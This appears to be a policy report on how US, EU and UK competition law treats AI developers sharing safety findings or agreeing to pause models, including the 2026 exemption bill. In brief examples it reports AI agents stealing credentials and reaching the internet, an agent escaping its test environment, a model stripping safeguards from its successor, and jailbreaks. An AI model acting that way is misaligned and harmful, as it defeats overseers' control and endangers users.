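States can also enforce antitrust law when the federal government does not. The Justice Department settled its case against the concert company Live Nation in 2026, but a group of states continued their own and won a jury verdict in April. In response to the federal inquiry, the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed special treatment for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. They accept that competitors may need some restrictions to make a useful project work, but each restriction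 has to be reasonably necessary to the project, and companies can't justify it merely by attaching it to something lawful. A sharing body could probably defend a secrecy rule on this basis, because members wouldn't share attacks without one. It would struggle more to defend a rule that made members launch their models at the same time.

### Fear or excuse?

It is hard to know how much antitrust law prevents sharing that would otherwise happen. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all suggested that it is an obstacle. According to an article in Just Security, employees of leading developers often say the same off the record and blame the caution of their companies' lawyers. Outsiders can't check these accounts. The article also comes from people whose institute advised on the 2026 bill that would exempt some AI cooperation, so they have an interest in the answer.

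The companies' critics see antitrust law as an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division until 2024, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

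The companies' conduct partly supports the critics. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, then several weeks old, didn't need a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman also saw no need to wait for an exemption. But neither man could easily have said that OpenAI needed one, because that would have cast doubt on talks it was already holding.

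The best evidence that companies really fear antitrust liability comes from adversarial distillation, the large-scale copying of competitors' models. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that antitrust law had made members take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect it. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. Meserole was asking Congress for clearer law, so he had a reason to stress the obstacle. OpenAI has confirmed sharing information to detect distillation, so Just Security goes too far in saying that American companies aren't working together on the problem. Still, members have a commercial reason to help one another stop the copying, so if they hold back even here, legal caution is a better explanation than selfishness.

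A developer that withholds an embarrassing finding to protect its reputation can cite antitrust law as a more respectable reason. The law probably also discourages some sharing of these findings, because a company lawyer may be blamed for approving a harmful exchange but rarely for blocking a useful one.

In the four-firm example, sharing a finding cost its owner 2. If the firm also sees a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost it 300, its expected cost rises to 5. If it receives its rivals' findings only when it shares, staying silent would lose it findings worth 18, so it should still share unless it thinks the chance of a lawsuit is above about 5 per cent. If it receives the findings anyway, the original cost of 2 is enough to deter it from sharing, even with the legal risk removed.

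Companies could provide better evidence of whether fear of antitrust holds researchers back, without revealing any findings. They could publish how many times a researcher asked to warn a competitor, how often lawyers refused, and how often the lawyers gave antitrust as the reason rather than trade secrets, liability or reputation. If the agencies issue guidance on AI, a change in these figures afterwards would help show whether that fear had been a barrier.

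## Exemptions by statute: the 2015 cyber threat law and the 2026 AI bill

Congress can exempt particular kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Unlike agency guidance, a statutory exemption binds the courts and protects companies against private lawsuits as well as government ones. Congress passed one for cyber threats in 2015. In July 2026 a bipartisan group proposed another for AI, which would cover agreements to delay models as well as exchanges of safety findings.

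### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers two kinds of information, neither of which companies have to share. Cyber threat indicators are details that help someone recognise an attack, such as the address of a hacker-controlled server or a method of getting past a security system. Defensive measures are ways to detect or stop an attack.

If a bank in Ohio finds a malicious program in an email to one of its clerks, it can send the program's digital fingerprint to other banks and to the federal government. It must first remove any personal data that it knows are there and that don't relate directly to the threat, so it removes the clerk's name but keeps the attacker's address.

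The bank then gets several protections, which the law firm Perkins Coie lists in *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Exchanging the fingerprint with competitors doesn't violate antitrust law. The bank isn't liable for monitoring its own systems or for disclosing personal information related to the threat. The public can't use freedom of information laws to obtain what the bank shared, and the bank keeps its trade secrets. AI companies cite most of the risks these protections cover, and an antitrust exemption alone would address only one of them.

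The Act doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up a market, or exchanging prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

The Act already covers some AI findings. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents stole credentials from Hugging Face. A list of those credentials would fit the Act because it would help other companies recognise an ordinary computer attack. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent is harder to fit, because it may not damage or expose anyone's computer system. Distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, may not fit either, because the Act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service.

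### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed during the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. After another short lapse, President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that ran until 30 September and also covered the earlier gap, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap funding law then extended the Act to 11 December.

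Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, is the main opponent of a longer renewal and wants the legislation to address his concerns about free speech. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) calls him a roadblock to an otherwise bipartisan effort. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep a clause in the House defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk.

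In early December it was still uncertain whether the 2015 Act would remain in force after the 11th. Congress had not agreed on another stopgap when it returned from Thanksgiving, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office had asked for one that would run to 31 March and keep existing exceptions. Those exceptions could include the 2015 Act, which the previous stopgap extended.

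Repeated deadlines make the Act a poor foundation for a permanent body. Each time one approached, company lawyers would have to reconsider what their staff could send. The Treasury Department runs a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in which companies and government agencies find and patch software vulnerabilities. Industry associations told House leaders in July that a lapse in the Act would put the whole programme at risk.

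### Did companies share more?

The law firm Wiley Rein says organisations have increased their sharing over the past decade, often relying on the Act. It credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. Companies and the FBI worked together and passed information to 80 other countries. But the firm advises companies on the Act, so it has an interest in the Act's success, and the companies might have cooperated against such a serious attack anyway.

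In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the government's automated sharing system had lost participants since 2020 and was carrying fewer indicators. The Act's protections had not changed, so they weren't enough to maintain the system's use. Companies may have moved to private channels, which the system's figures would not include.

The first lapse, which left companies without the Act's protection for six weeks in autumn 2025, is a rough test of the Act's effect. It seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the law, or they may have relied on the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement about cyber threats. Six weeks is also too short to show what would have happened over ten years without the Act. Still, none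 of this evidence suggests that an antitrust exemption alone would produce many more AI safety findings.

### Six risks in the 2026 bill

The AI bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 in the U.S. Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House), covers six risks. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The examples here are invented.

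| Covered risk | A finding that might qualify |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | One Chinese company is using thousands of accounts to copy a model |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | A model can correct the mistakes in a recipe for a nerve agent |
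| AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes people to lose control of it | An agent can shut down a city's water pumps |
| AI substantially weakens people's ability to oversee, contain or switch it off | An agent escapes from a closed test environment |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above | A model removes safeguards from the successor it is helping to train |
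| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that could lead to any of these dangers, or that benefits one of the four countries | Someone has planted a hidden flaw in widely used training data |

The fourth risk would have covered a private warning from OpenAI in May 2026 that its agents were reaching the internet. The bill leaves out many ordinary harms, such as discrimination or a chatbot that tells patients to stop taking their medication.

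The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese copying. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, says Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. But the second to fifth risks can arise without foreign involvement, and the bill also protects agreements that have little to do with copying.

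### Sharing a finding

The bill's first protection is for exchanging information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance can include software, hardware, data and staff, so Google could lend engineers to Anthropic to help repair a flaw. Companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, although the bill allows an insubstantial part of the action to serve other purposes. A test file that happens to reveal a model's speed would probably still qualify, but a briefing split evenly between the flaw and next year's products would not.

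A recipient must also use the finding for security and have reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses. If Microsoft told Amazon about a jailbreak, Amazon might share it with the engineers who test safeguards but not with the sales team. In the Egmont Group, the supplier decides who else may see its information. The bill has no such rule, so the companies would have to add one by contract.

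Under the bill, Amazon would lose its exemption if its sales team used the jailbreak to win Microsoft's customers. Microsoft wouldn't lose its own exemption for Amazon's misconduct, which makes sharing safer for an honest sender.

The bill lacks the 2015 Act's other protections. A customer could still sue Microsoft for harm that the flaw caused, and the bill doesn't preserve trade secrets or keep findings that companies send to the government out of public records. It also doesn't require companies to remove personal data. A press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), quotes Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who argues that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". They would lose antitrust law as an excuse, but could still cite liability or trade secrets.

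### Agreeing to delay a model

The second protection covers competitors that agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Their only purpose must be to reduce a covered risk. Before they begin, they must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice detailing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

Requiring notice is much less demanding than requiring approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay, so two companies could notify the department and stop training the same day. The department may use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. It must also keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn why a model was late.

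Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a delay of this kind is hard to arrange under current law. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, because pausing alone would mostly change which company was ahead. Felstead describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the danger.

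A pause would work best with firm commitments, checks and consequences for cheating. But a plaintiff would use the same features to prove an unlawful agreement, so a more reliable pause carries a greater legal risk. The bill would remove this conflict for companies that met its conditions.

The sharing protection explicitly bars price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information, but this bar doesn't apply to agreements to delay releases. The summary from Schiff's office lists price-fixing and boycotts among the things that stay illegal, without mentioning that the bar doesn't cover those agreements. A press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), also says the bill prohibits price-fixing and boycotts, and omits delayed releases from its list of key provisions.

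The drafters may have limited the bar because any agreement to hold back products resembles the conduct it forbids. The exclusive-purpose test still provides some protection. If two developers agreed to delay their models and raise their prices, the price increase would not reduce the risk, so it should fall outside the exemption.

Boycotts are harder to distinguish from safety measures. Suppose three developers agree not to let a start-up build on their models because its safeguards against weapons advice are weak. They could describe this as a limit on deployment, which the bill allows, while the start-up could call it a boycott. If the bar covered agreements on delay, the start-up would have a clear argument. Otherwise, the case would depend on the three developers' purpose.

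### Who has to prove what

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company sued by a customer must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill requires. It would therefore need records of why it sent each finding and who received it.

An affirmative defence might not spare a company the cost of a lawsuit. In the earlier four-firm example, a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing 300 added 3 to the original sharing cost of 2. If the bill halved that chance and let the firm win sooner, at a cost of 100, the legal risk would add only 0.5. Sharing would then cost the firm 2.5 instead of 5, but the firm would still lose by sharing if it received its rivals' findings anyway.

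The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an exchange or a delay. The companies would lose their protection against an injunction if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

This last condition could matter a great deal for a pause. AI development by China is a covered risk if it seriously threatens national security. An Attorney General could therefore argue that an American pause would make the country less safe by letting Chinese developers catch up. In September, President Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax", according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, so companies could hardly count on his administration to accept a long delay. A court would still have to decide whether the evidence supported the Attorney General's argument.

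### Exchanges A, B and C under the bill

| Exchange | Would the bill protect it? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A: a method that defeats several companies' safeguards | Yes, in the most serious cases | The method has to create one of the six risks |
| B: dangerous-capability scores of an unreleased model | Probably | The scores have to concern a covered risk, and the recipient has to control their use |
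| C: a planned release date that depends on a safety repair | Probably not, if the sender only mentions the date | The date would have to serve a security purpose |
| C, with an agreement to delay | Yes | The companies have to notify the Justice Department first |

In exchange A, many jailbreaks would qualify because of the worst use they make possible. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer any forbidden question would qualify because it could help someone build a weapon, even if most people used it for pranks. A jailbreak that only makes a model swear would not qualify.

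The scores in exchange B could qualify if they measured hacking or knowledge of pathogens, but it is less clear that a general programming score would. The 2015 Act explicitly denies protection to exchanges about future competitive planning. The 2026 bill omits those words, which makes it easier to share results before a release. It relies instead on the recipient's internal controls, which could keep the scores away from the product team but would work poorly at a company where one executive decides both safety and product strategy.

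In Exchange C, a developer that mentioned it was moving a launch from March to June would have trouble showing that competitors needed the date to find the same fault. If it instead agreed with a competitor that both would wait until June for a repair, and they notified the Justice Department, the bill could protect them. Oddly, the more restrictive arrangement would have the clearer protection, because the bill treats the delay itself as a safety measure. The companies would still have to identify the danger, and a notice that AI was advancing too fast would probably be too vague.

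### Could a foreign institute take part?

The exemption covers "non-Federal entities", a term the bill takes from the 2015 Act. The Act's definition includes private organisations and state, tribal and local governments, but excludes any "foreign power". American surveillance law defines a foreign power to include foreign governments and their components. The exemption would therefore not cover AISI, which is part of the British government, or the government institutes of Japan and Kenya.

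This wouldn't stop Anthropic from giving AISI a finding. AISI doesn't sell models, so a report from one company to the institute raises little antitrust risk. But if AISI passed findings between Anthropic and Google, the companies could argue that they were exchanging information with each other and only using AISI to relay it. The bill doesn't settle whether this would count as an exchange between the companies. The same doubt might apply to a treaty organisation controlled by several governments.

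A private intermediary would qualify more easily under the bill. Schiff's office says companies could coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, other industry groups, or American government offices such as CAISI. A private foreign developer such as Mistral could probably qualify too.

### Latta's amendment and the defence bill

A month before the sponsors introduced the bill, Latta had offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covers nearly the same six risks and also limits the bar on price-fixing and boycotts to sharing. Its main differences concern delay and enforcement:

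| | July bill | Latta's June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct on delay | Coordinating or entering into agreements to delay | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delay |
| Recipient of the notice | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | Attorney General and FTC |
| Who may seek an injunction | Attorney General | Attorney General or FTC |
| When the government can defeat the protection | The companies fail to prove their purpose, or the Attorney General shows that overall risk would probably rise | Either agency determines that the companies lack good faith or are otherwise unreasonably anticompetitive |

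Latta's amendment gives companies less certainty. It clearly protects discussions about a delay, but a plaintiff could argue that it doesn't protect the resulting agreement. An agency could also remove the immunity by its own determination, while the July bill requires proof in court. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson distrusts the leading companies' safety campaign, so his role would matter. The July bill gives the FTC no part in the notices or injunctions.

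Neither version is certain to become law. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Riley in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Latta and the other sponsors introduced the separate bill the next day, which suggests that the House vote had not given them everything they wanted. In September, a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal quoted an unnamed source as saying the proposal was now part of a defence bill. Gold (2026) also reported, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year.

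But the Senate had failed in July to begin debate on its defence bill, and negotiators could still remove the exemption. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators were expected to release the final text within days. She described three chip export measures that they planned to include. The exemption wasn't among them, but her article was about chips, so this is weak evidence that they had dropped it.

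If the defence bill omits the exemption, supporters of the exemption will probably have to start again in the Congress that begins on 3 January. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Four of the AI bill's eleven original sponsors are Democrats, so it could survive the change.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

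Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for one in his company's talks with Anthropic and Google. Both positions can be reasonable, because whether companies need an exemption depends on what they want to do.

Lehane was talking about existing work on safety, and the companies had not announced an agreement to slow down. If the talks concern how to test models or stop an attack, the companies have a good defence under current law. Jonathan Kanter, the former antitrust chief, takes the same view of safety cooperation. But an agreement to stop training would restrict the companies' output, and neither man's argument shows that such an agreement would be legal.

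The bill's supporters reply that companies share less, even when sharing is lawful, if their lawyers are unsure of the law. Google endorsed the bill because it would provide clear rules for exchanging information about threats and for work on standards and tests. Google was the only frontier developer among the supporters listed by Schiff's office. The others ranged from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, to the trade group for software companies.

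This breadth of support is good evidence that people with different aims see a problem, but they may not support every part of the bill for the same reason. Many of the supporters' statements concern espionage and threat information. Slater, who chairs competition policy at the think tank American Compass, accepts that sharing between rivals can harm competition but thinks the bill keeps the risk small. Her argument is strongest for exchange A, which reveals the least about the sender's plans.

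PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology companies, lawmakers and regulators fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Ferguson's "moat" charge is based on the same fear. If large developers share simple warnings, the danger is that they would fix flaws sooner than companies outside the group. The bill excludes boycotts in the sharing of findings from its protection, but it doesn't require a group to admit anyone.

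A pause could help or hurt smaller companies. If only the three largest developers stopped training for six months, a start-up could use the time to catch up. The start-up would have more to fear if the three agreed to withhold a model it needed for its own product, or if customers began to demand the expensive tests the three had designed for themselves. Notifying the Justice Department would do little to help the start-up, because the department would have to keep the notice secret.

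Congress could avoid some of these problems by separating the two parts of the bill. It could protect urgent safety warnings now and require stronger supervision of pauses in AI development, such as a time limit or a public explanation once the danger had passed. Companies could then warn each other about a jailbreak without waiting for politicians to settle whether development should slow down.

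Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies but supports a narrow one with conditions. For pauses, he also suggests that Congress could require developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger. Obeying the law would not be a conspiracy, and the duty could apply to every developer, not only those that joined an agreement. Felstead considers this the least likely solution in the near term. Congress would first have to decide which capabilities were dangerous enough and who should measure them.

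An American exemption would also leave foreign competition law unchanged. Anthropic wants a pause to include leading developers in several countries, so the companies would still need to know what European and British authorities allow.

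## Competition law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

If Congress passed the 2026 AI bill, its exemption would bind American courts but not European ones. The European Commission can apply EU competition law to any foreign company that has customers in the EU or otherwise affects trade there. Britain has its own competition law and authority. If OpenAI and Google agreed in California to delay their models, and customers in Paris and London got them late, the Commission and the British authority could both investigate.

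EU fines for breaching competition law can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover (Hua and Belfield, 2021). A developer with sales of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €5 billion, even if it earned little of that money in Europe. Private claims can cost more. The Commission did not fine Mastercard when it ruled against the company's fees, but a later British lawsuit sought £14 billion for 46 million consumers.

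Permission from the US government would not be a defence under EU competition law. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), companies escape the rules only if national law requires their conduct or leaves them no room to compete, and government encouragement isn't enough. The American bill would allow companies to cooperate but not require them to. In September 2026 Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for competition, said the EU must keep its rules for technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026).

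### Article 101 and its exceptions

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and could affect trade between member states. It also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement.

Some conduct, such as price-fixing, is so likely to cause harm that the Commission doesn't have to show its effect on the market. Such conduct restricts competition "by object". In other cases, the Commission compares the market with how it would probably have looked without the cooperation. If prices, output, quality, variety or innovation are noticeably worse, the companies have restricted competition "by effect".

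Companies can defend either type of restriction by proving that it meets four conditions. Suppose three developers agree that none will release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it, which delays each launch by a month:

| Condition | What the developers would have to prove |
|---|---|
| The agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress | The tests find dangerous faults |
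| The restriction is indispensable | They couldn't get the same benefit if each company arranged its own tests |
| Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit | Safer models at least make up for the month's delay |
| The companies can't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products | They still compete on price, quality and features |

This differs from American law, under which a court won't consider a justification for conduct that is illegal per se. But the European defence is demanding, especially the condition about consumers, whom the guidelines define as the companies' customers and later buyers. The developers could argue that a customer such as a bank gets a more secure model. It would be harder to count the benefit to people who never use the model but might die in an attack planned with its help.

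The Commission generally considers an agreement between competitors too minor to matter if together they hold no more than 10 per cent of any affected market, unless the agreement restricts competition by object. Two start-ups could use this rule, but the largest developers almost certainly could not.

### Old scores and new ones

The Commission treats information as commercially sensitive if a company in a competitive market would normally keep it from its rivals. Prices, costs, production capacity and plans to enter a market usually qualify, while non-confidential technical matters that concern a whole industry, including health and safety, usually do not.

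Four features of the information can raise or lower the risk. The examples are invented:

| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Scores of a model that its developer replaced two years ago | Scores of a model due next month |
| Detail | "A recent model failed this test" | "OpenAI's next model failed 30 of 100 tests" |
| Aggregation | A yearly total of incidents at 20 developers | Separate monthly figures for each of three developers |
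| Publicity | Results that anyone can read on a website | Fuller results that only competitors receive |

The age at which information becomes harmless to competition depends on the industry, though in past cases the Commission treated company data more than a year old as historical. AI developers replace their models quickly, so a model's score may lose its commercial value in less than a year, but by then a warning based on it may also have lost much of its safety value.

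Aggregating data is a poor safeguard against collusion when there are only a few companies. If four developers had secretly agreed to slow down, they could detect cheating from a monthly total of the computing power they used for training. The others might not need to know which developer had cheated, because they could all abandon the agreement in response.

Publishing information can also carry legal risk. The guidelines describe a chief executive who tells investors that she would follow any price increase her competitors announced. The Commission could treat this as an invitation to collude, and it advises companies not to announce strategic steps that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same closely resembles such an announcement. The Commission would have to consider that the statement's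 purpose is very different from raising prices, but a safety motive alone wouldn't determine whether it was lawful.

### How the answers change for exchanges A, B and C

| Exchange | Risk under current American law | Risk under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| A: a method that defeats several companies' safeguards | Low | Low |
| B: dangerous-capability scores of an unreleased model | Moderate | Moderate to high, because they may reveal a future product's features |
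| C: a planned release date that depends on a safety repair | High | High, and a single message may be enough |
| C, with an agreement to delay | High, and possibly illegal per se | High, and probably a restriction by object, though the companies can try to justify it |

In the guidelines' closest example to exchange A, a brand owner gives a social media platform the details of a counterfeiter and asks it to warn other platforms. The Commission says that sharing these details does not restrict competition by object and is unlikely to involve commercially sensitive information. It recommends keeping records and signing non-disclosure agreements. Sharing a jailbreak is similar because it identifies a threat and reveals almost nothing about the sender's plans.

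The counterfeiting example also supports sharing the account details of companies that copy models through distillation. However, a company that copies a model may compete with the developers that block it, whereas the counterfeiter doesn't compete with social media platforms. The developers would therefore have to make sure they were stopping the copying and not just shutting out a cheaper rival.

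Exchange B is riskier in Europe because the Commission has treated exchanges about future product features as restrictions by object. The guidelines cite its 2021 decision against German carmakers over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Under the guidelines, competitors who lobby together on environmental law may compare old data about their products, but they risk breaking competition law if they discuss products in development and reach an understanding that none will be greener than the law requires.

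Dangerous-capability scores could raise the same problem. Competitors can learn from a hacking score how useful the next model may be to a security company, so the score describes a feature customers would pay for. A score for advice on nerve agents has much less commercial value. Developers could therefore lower the risk by sending only the weapons results.

The clearest difference from American law concerns exchange C. In the United States, one message about a release date doesn't prove an agreement, but in the EU, the authorities can presume that a company uses sensitive information it receives from a competitor. If Anthropic told Google that it had moved a launch from March to June, Google should reply that it doesn't want such information, or report the message to the authorities. If Google said nothing and then delayed its own model, it would have to rebut the presumption that the message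 influenced its decision.

An agreement to delay would be harder still to defend. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects established companies. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they don't stop other companies from entering the market or growing. A pause that applied only to the most dangerous training runs, and ended once the danger was fixed, would be easier to defend than a general slowdown. Notifying the US Justice Department, as the 2026 bill requires, would not help companies defend an agreement under EU competition law.

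### Using an intermediary

A company may break competition law if it gives sensitive information to an intermediary and agrees that the intermediary will pass it to competitors, or if it could have foreseen this and accepted the risk. The intermediary may also be liable if it knowingly helps the companies collude.

European authorities are already looking at such arrangements. In February 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider, according to Mayer Brown. The following month, the acting head of the Commission's competition department said that it was examining pricing algorithms on a large scale and that the Commission could pursue such cases without proving a formal agreement.

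The guidelines describe two ways to make an exchange safer. A company can create a clean team, a small group of employees who have no part in commercial decisions and must keep what they receive secret. The internal controls in the American bill could take this form. Alternatively, companies can appoint an independent trustee to collect their data and return only combined results. In exchange B, a trustee could receive the scores of every unreleased model and tell governments that one had crossed a threshold, without telling competitors which one.

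In one example in the guidelines, medicine makers pool data to prevent shortages. The Commission suggests that a consultant collect the data and give the companies combined figures. If they need to exchange anything more, they should limit it to what the task requires, keep records and stop once the shortage is no longer urgent. AI developers could use similar limits during an emergency, such as an attack spreading through several companies' models.

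### Open doors and open standards

The Commission also worries that non-members may fall behind if a shared database covers much of a market and its members refuse or delay access for them. The guidelines cite a 2022 case about an Irish insurance database whose participants held 98 per cent of the market.

Members may charge a reasonable fee and require newcomers to contribute data. In principle, EU law therefore allows the exclusion rule from the earlier four-firm example if the conditions of access are fair, objective, transparent and the same for everyone.

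The guidelines are similarly open to common technical standards. A standard for keeping AI agents inside their test environments would generally not restrict competition if:

- every affected competitor could help to write it
- companies could follow the work as it progressed
- nobody had to comply with it
- anyone could use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standard that doesn't meet all of these conditions may still be legal, but the members have to examine its effects. Voluntary standards create a difficulty for safety, because a developer with poor containment could ignore them. Members could make the standard binding on themselves, but this would increase the legal risk. Pressuring outsiders not to sell models that don't comply could be a restriction by object. The standards authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would face these questions if it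 applied its rules in Europe.

### Asking before sharing

The Commission expects companies to assess most agreements themselves, but under a notice it revised in 2022, it can issue an informal guidance letter on a new or unresolved question. It chooses which requests to answer, and its letters do not bind the courts. AI developers could reasonably argue that a permanent exchange of safety findings raises a new question, but the procedure would not help with an urgent warning.

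Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 prohibits anticompetitive agreements but exempts some on conditions similar to those in Article 101. For environmental agreements, the CMA supplemented these rules in October 2023 with its *Green Agreements Guidance* and an "open-door policy". The policy is meant for companies that are still unsure after reading the guidance. It lets a company, trade association or charity describe a planned agreement to the CMA and ask for informal guidance before anyone signs it.

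The CMA also said it did not expect to take action against agreements that followed the guidance, according to *Green Agreements guidance launched by Competition and Markets Authority*. Companies have used the policy, and Ashurst's *CMA publishes informal guidance under Green Agreements Guidance* reports that the CMA had published two informal opinions by 20 March 2024.

Asking the CMA for an opinion in advance could be a good model for sharing AI safety findings. Suppose six developers wanted to exchange jailbreaks through a trustee. They could show the CMA their rules on membership, secrecy and use without revealing any jailbreaks. The CMA could object to a clause that mentioned launch dates, and the developers could remove it before they started. If the CMA then published its opinion, smaller companies could copy the arrangement.

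The CMA gives agreements on climate change special treatment. Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements* reports that the CMA justified this by the size of the risk, the degree of public concern, and binding national and international commitments. Supporters of AI safety cooperation could make similar arguments about risk and public concern, but they would have more trouble pointing to binding commitments, because the main international statements on AI safety are voluntary.

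### Hua and Belfield's early analysis

Hua and Belfield published their study in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* in 2021, before the current guidelines and most of the exchanges between frontier developers. They examined 14 forms of cooperation. Some were for the distant future, such as OpenAI's charter promise to help a competitor, or a promise to share out enormous profits from AI. Others, such as exchanging information and setting standards, could start immediately.

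Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, concluded that these forms of cooperation should not raise serious competition concerns if companies structured them carefully. Companies could design an agreement to avoid restricting competition, or rely on the four conditions if it did. Hua and Belfield assumed that both competition law and safety cooperation should succeed, and did not try to decide whether competition law makes AI safer overall.

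They argue that responsible development is an essential part of how AI companies compete, because a company that falls short can lose customers and its reputation. This gives companies a reason to share incidents and improve their products. But if companies compete on safety, an agreement that sets a common level of safety can restrict competition. A shared minimum that any developer may exceed is much easier to defend than a promise not to exceed it.

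### What the authorities have said about AI

By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the CMA appeared to have issued competition guidance specifically on sharing AI safety findings. The Commission's public comments have mostly concerned the speed of AI development.

After Dario Amodei called in September for a slowdown, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said he was not aware of any contact from Anthropic about the proposal, and that the Commission wouldn't hold such bilateral talks anyway. Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* also quotes him as saying that companies have to prove their services are safe. Regnier speaks for the Commission on technology, so his answer doesn't rule out a formal request to its competition officials, but it gives developers little reason to expect quick private reassurance.

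The Commission's leaders then differed in emphasis. On 16 September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). A day later, Perlman reported that the EU's top competition enforcer saw competition as a protection against AI's dangers (*EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, 2026).

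Both could be right if governments limited the pace of AI development and companies competed within those limits. The enforcer's view is a greater obstacle to a pause that the companies arrange among themselves. To justify the pause, they would have to persuade an authority that less competition would make AI safer, when its own chief has argued that competition reduces the risk.

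## What a body for AI safety findings would need

Neither American nor European competition law rules out developers telling one another about ways to bypass their safeguards, as in exchange A. By late 2026, several arrangements were producing or sharing AI safety findings, but few would get a warning to a competitor whose model had the same flaw.

### Where findings go now

| Arrangement | What it produces | Who receives it | Can it go further? |
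|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Authorities have to keep it confidential |
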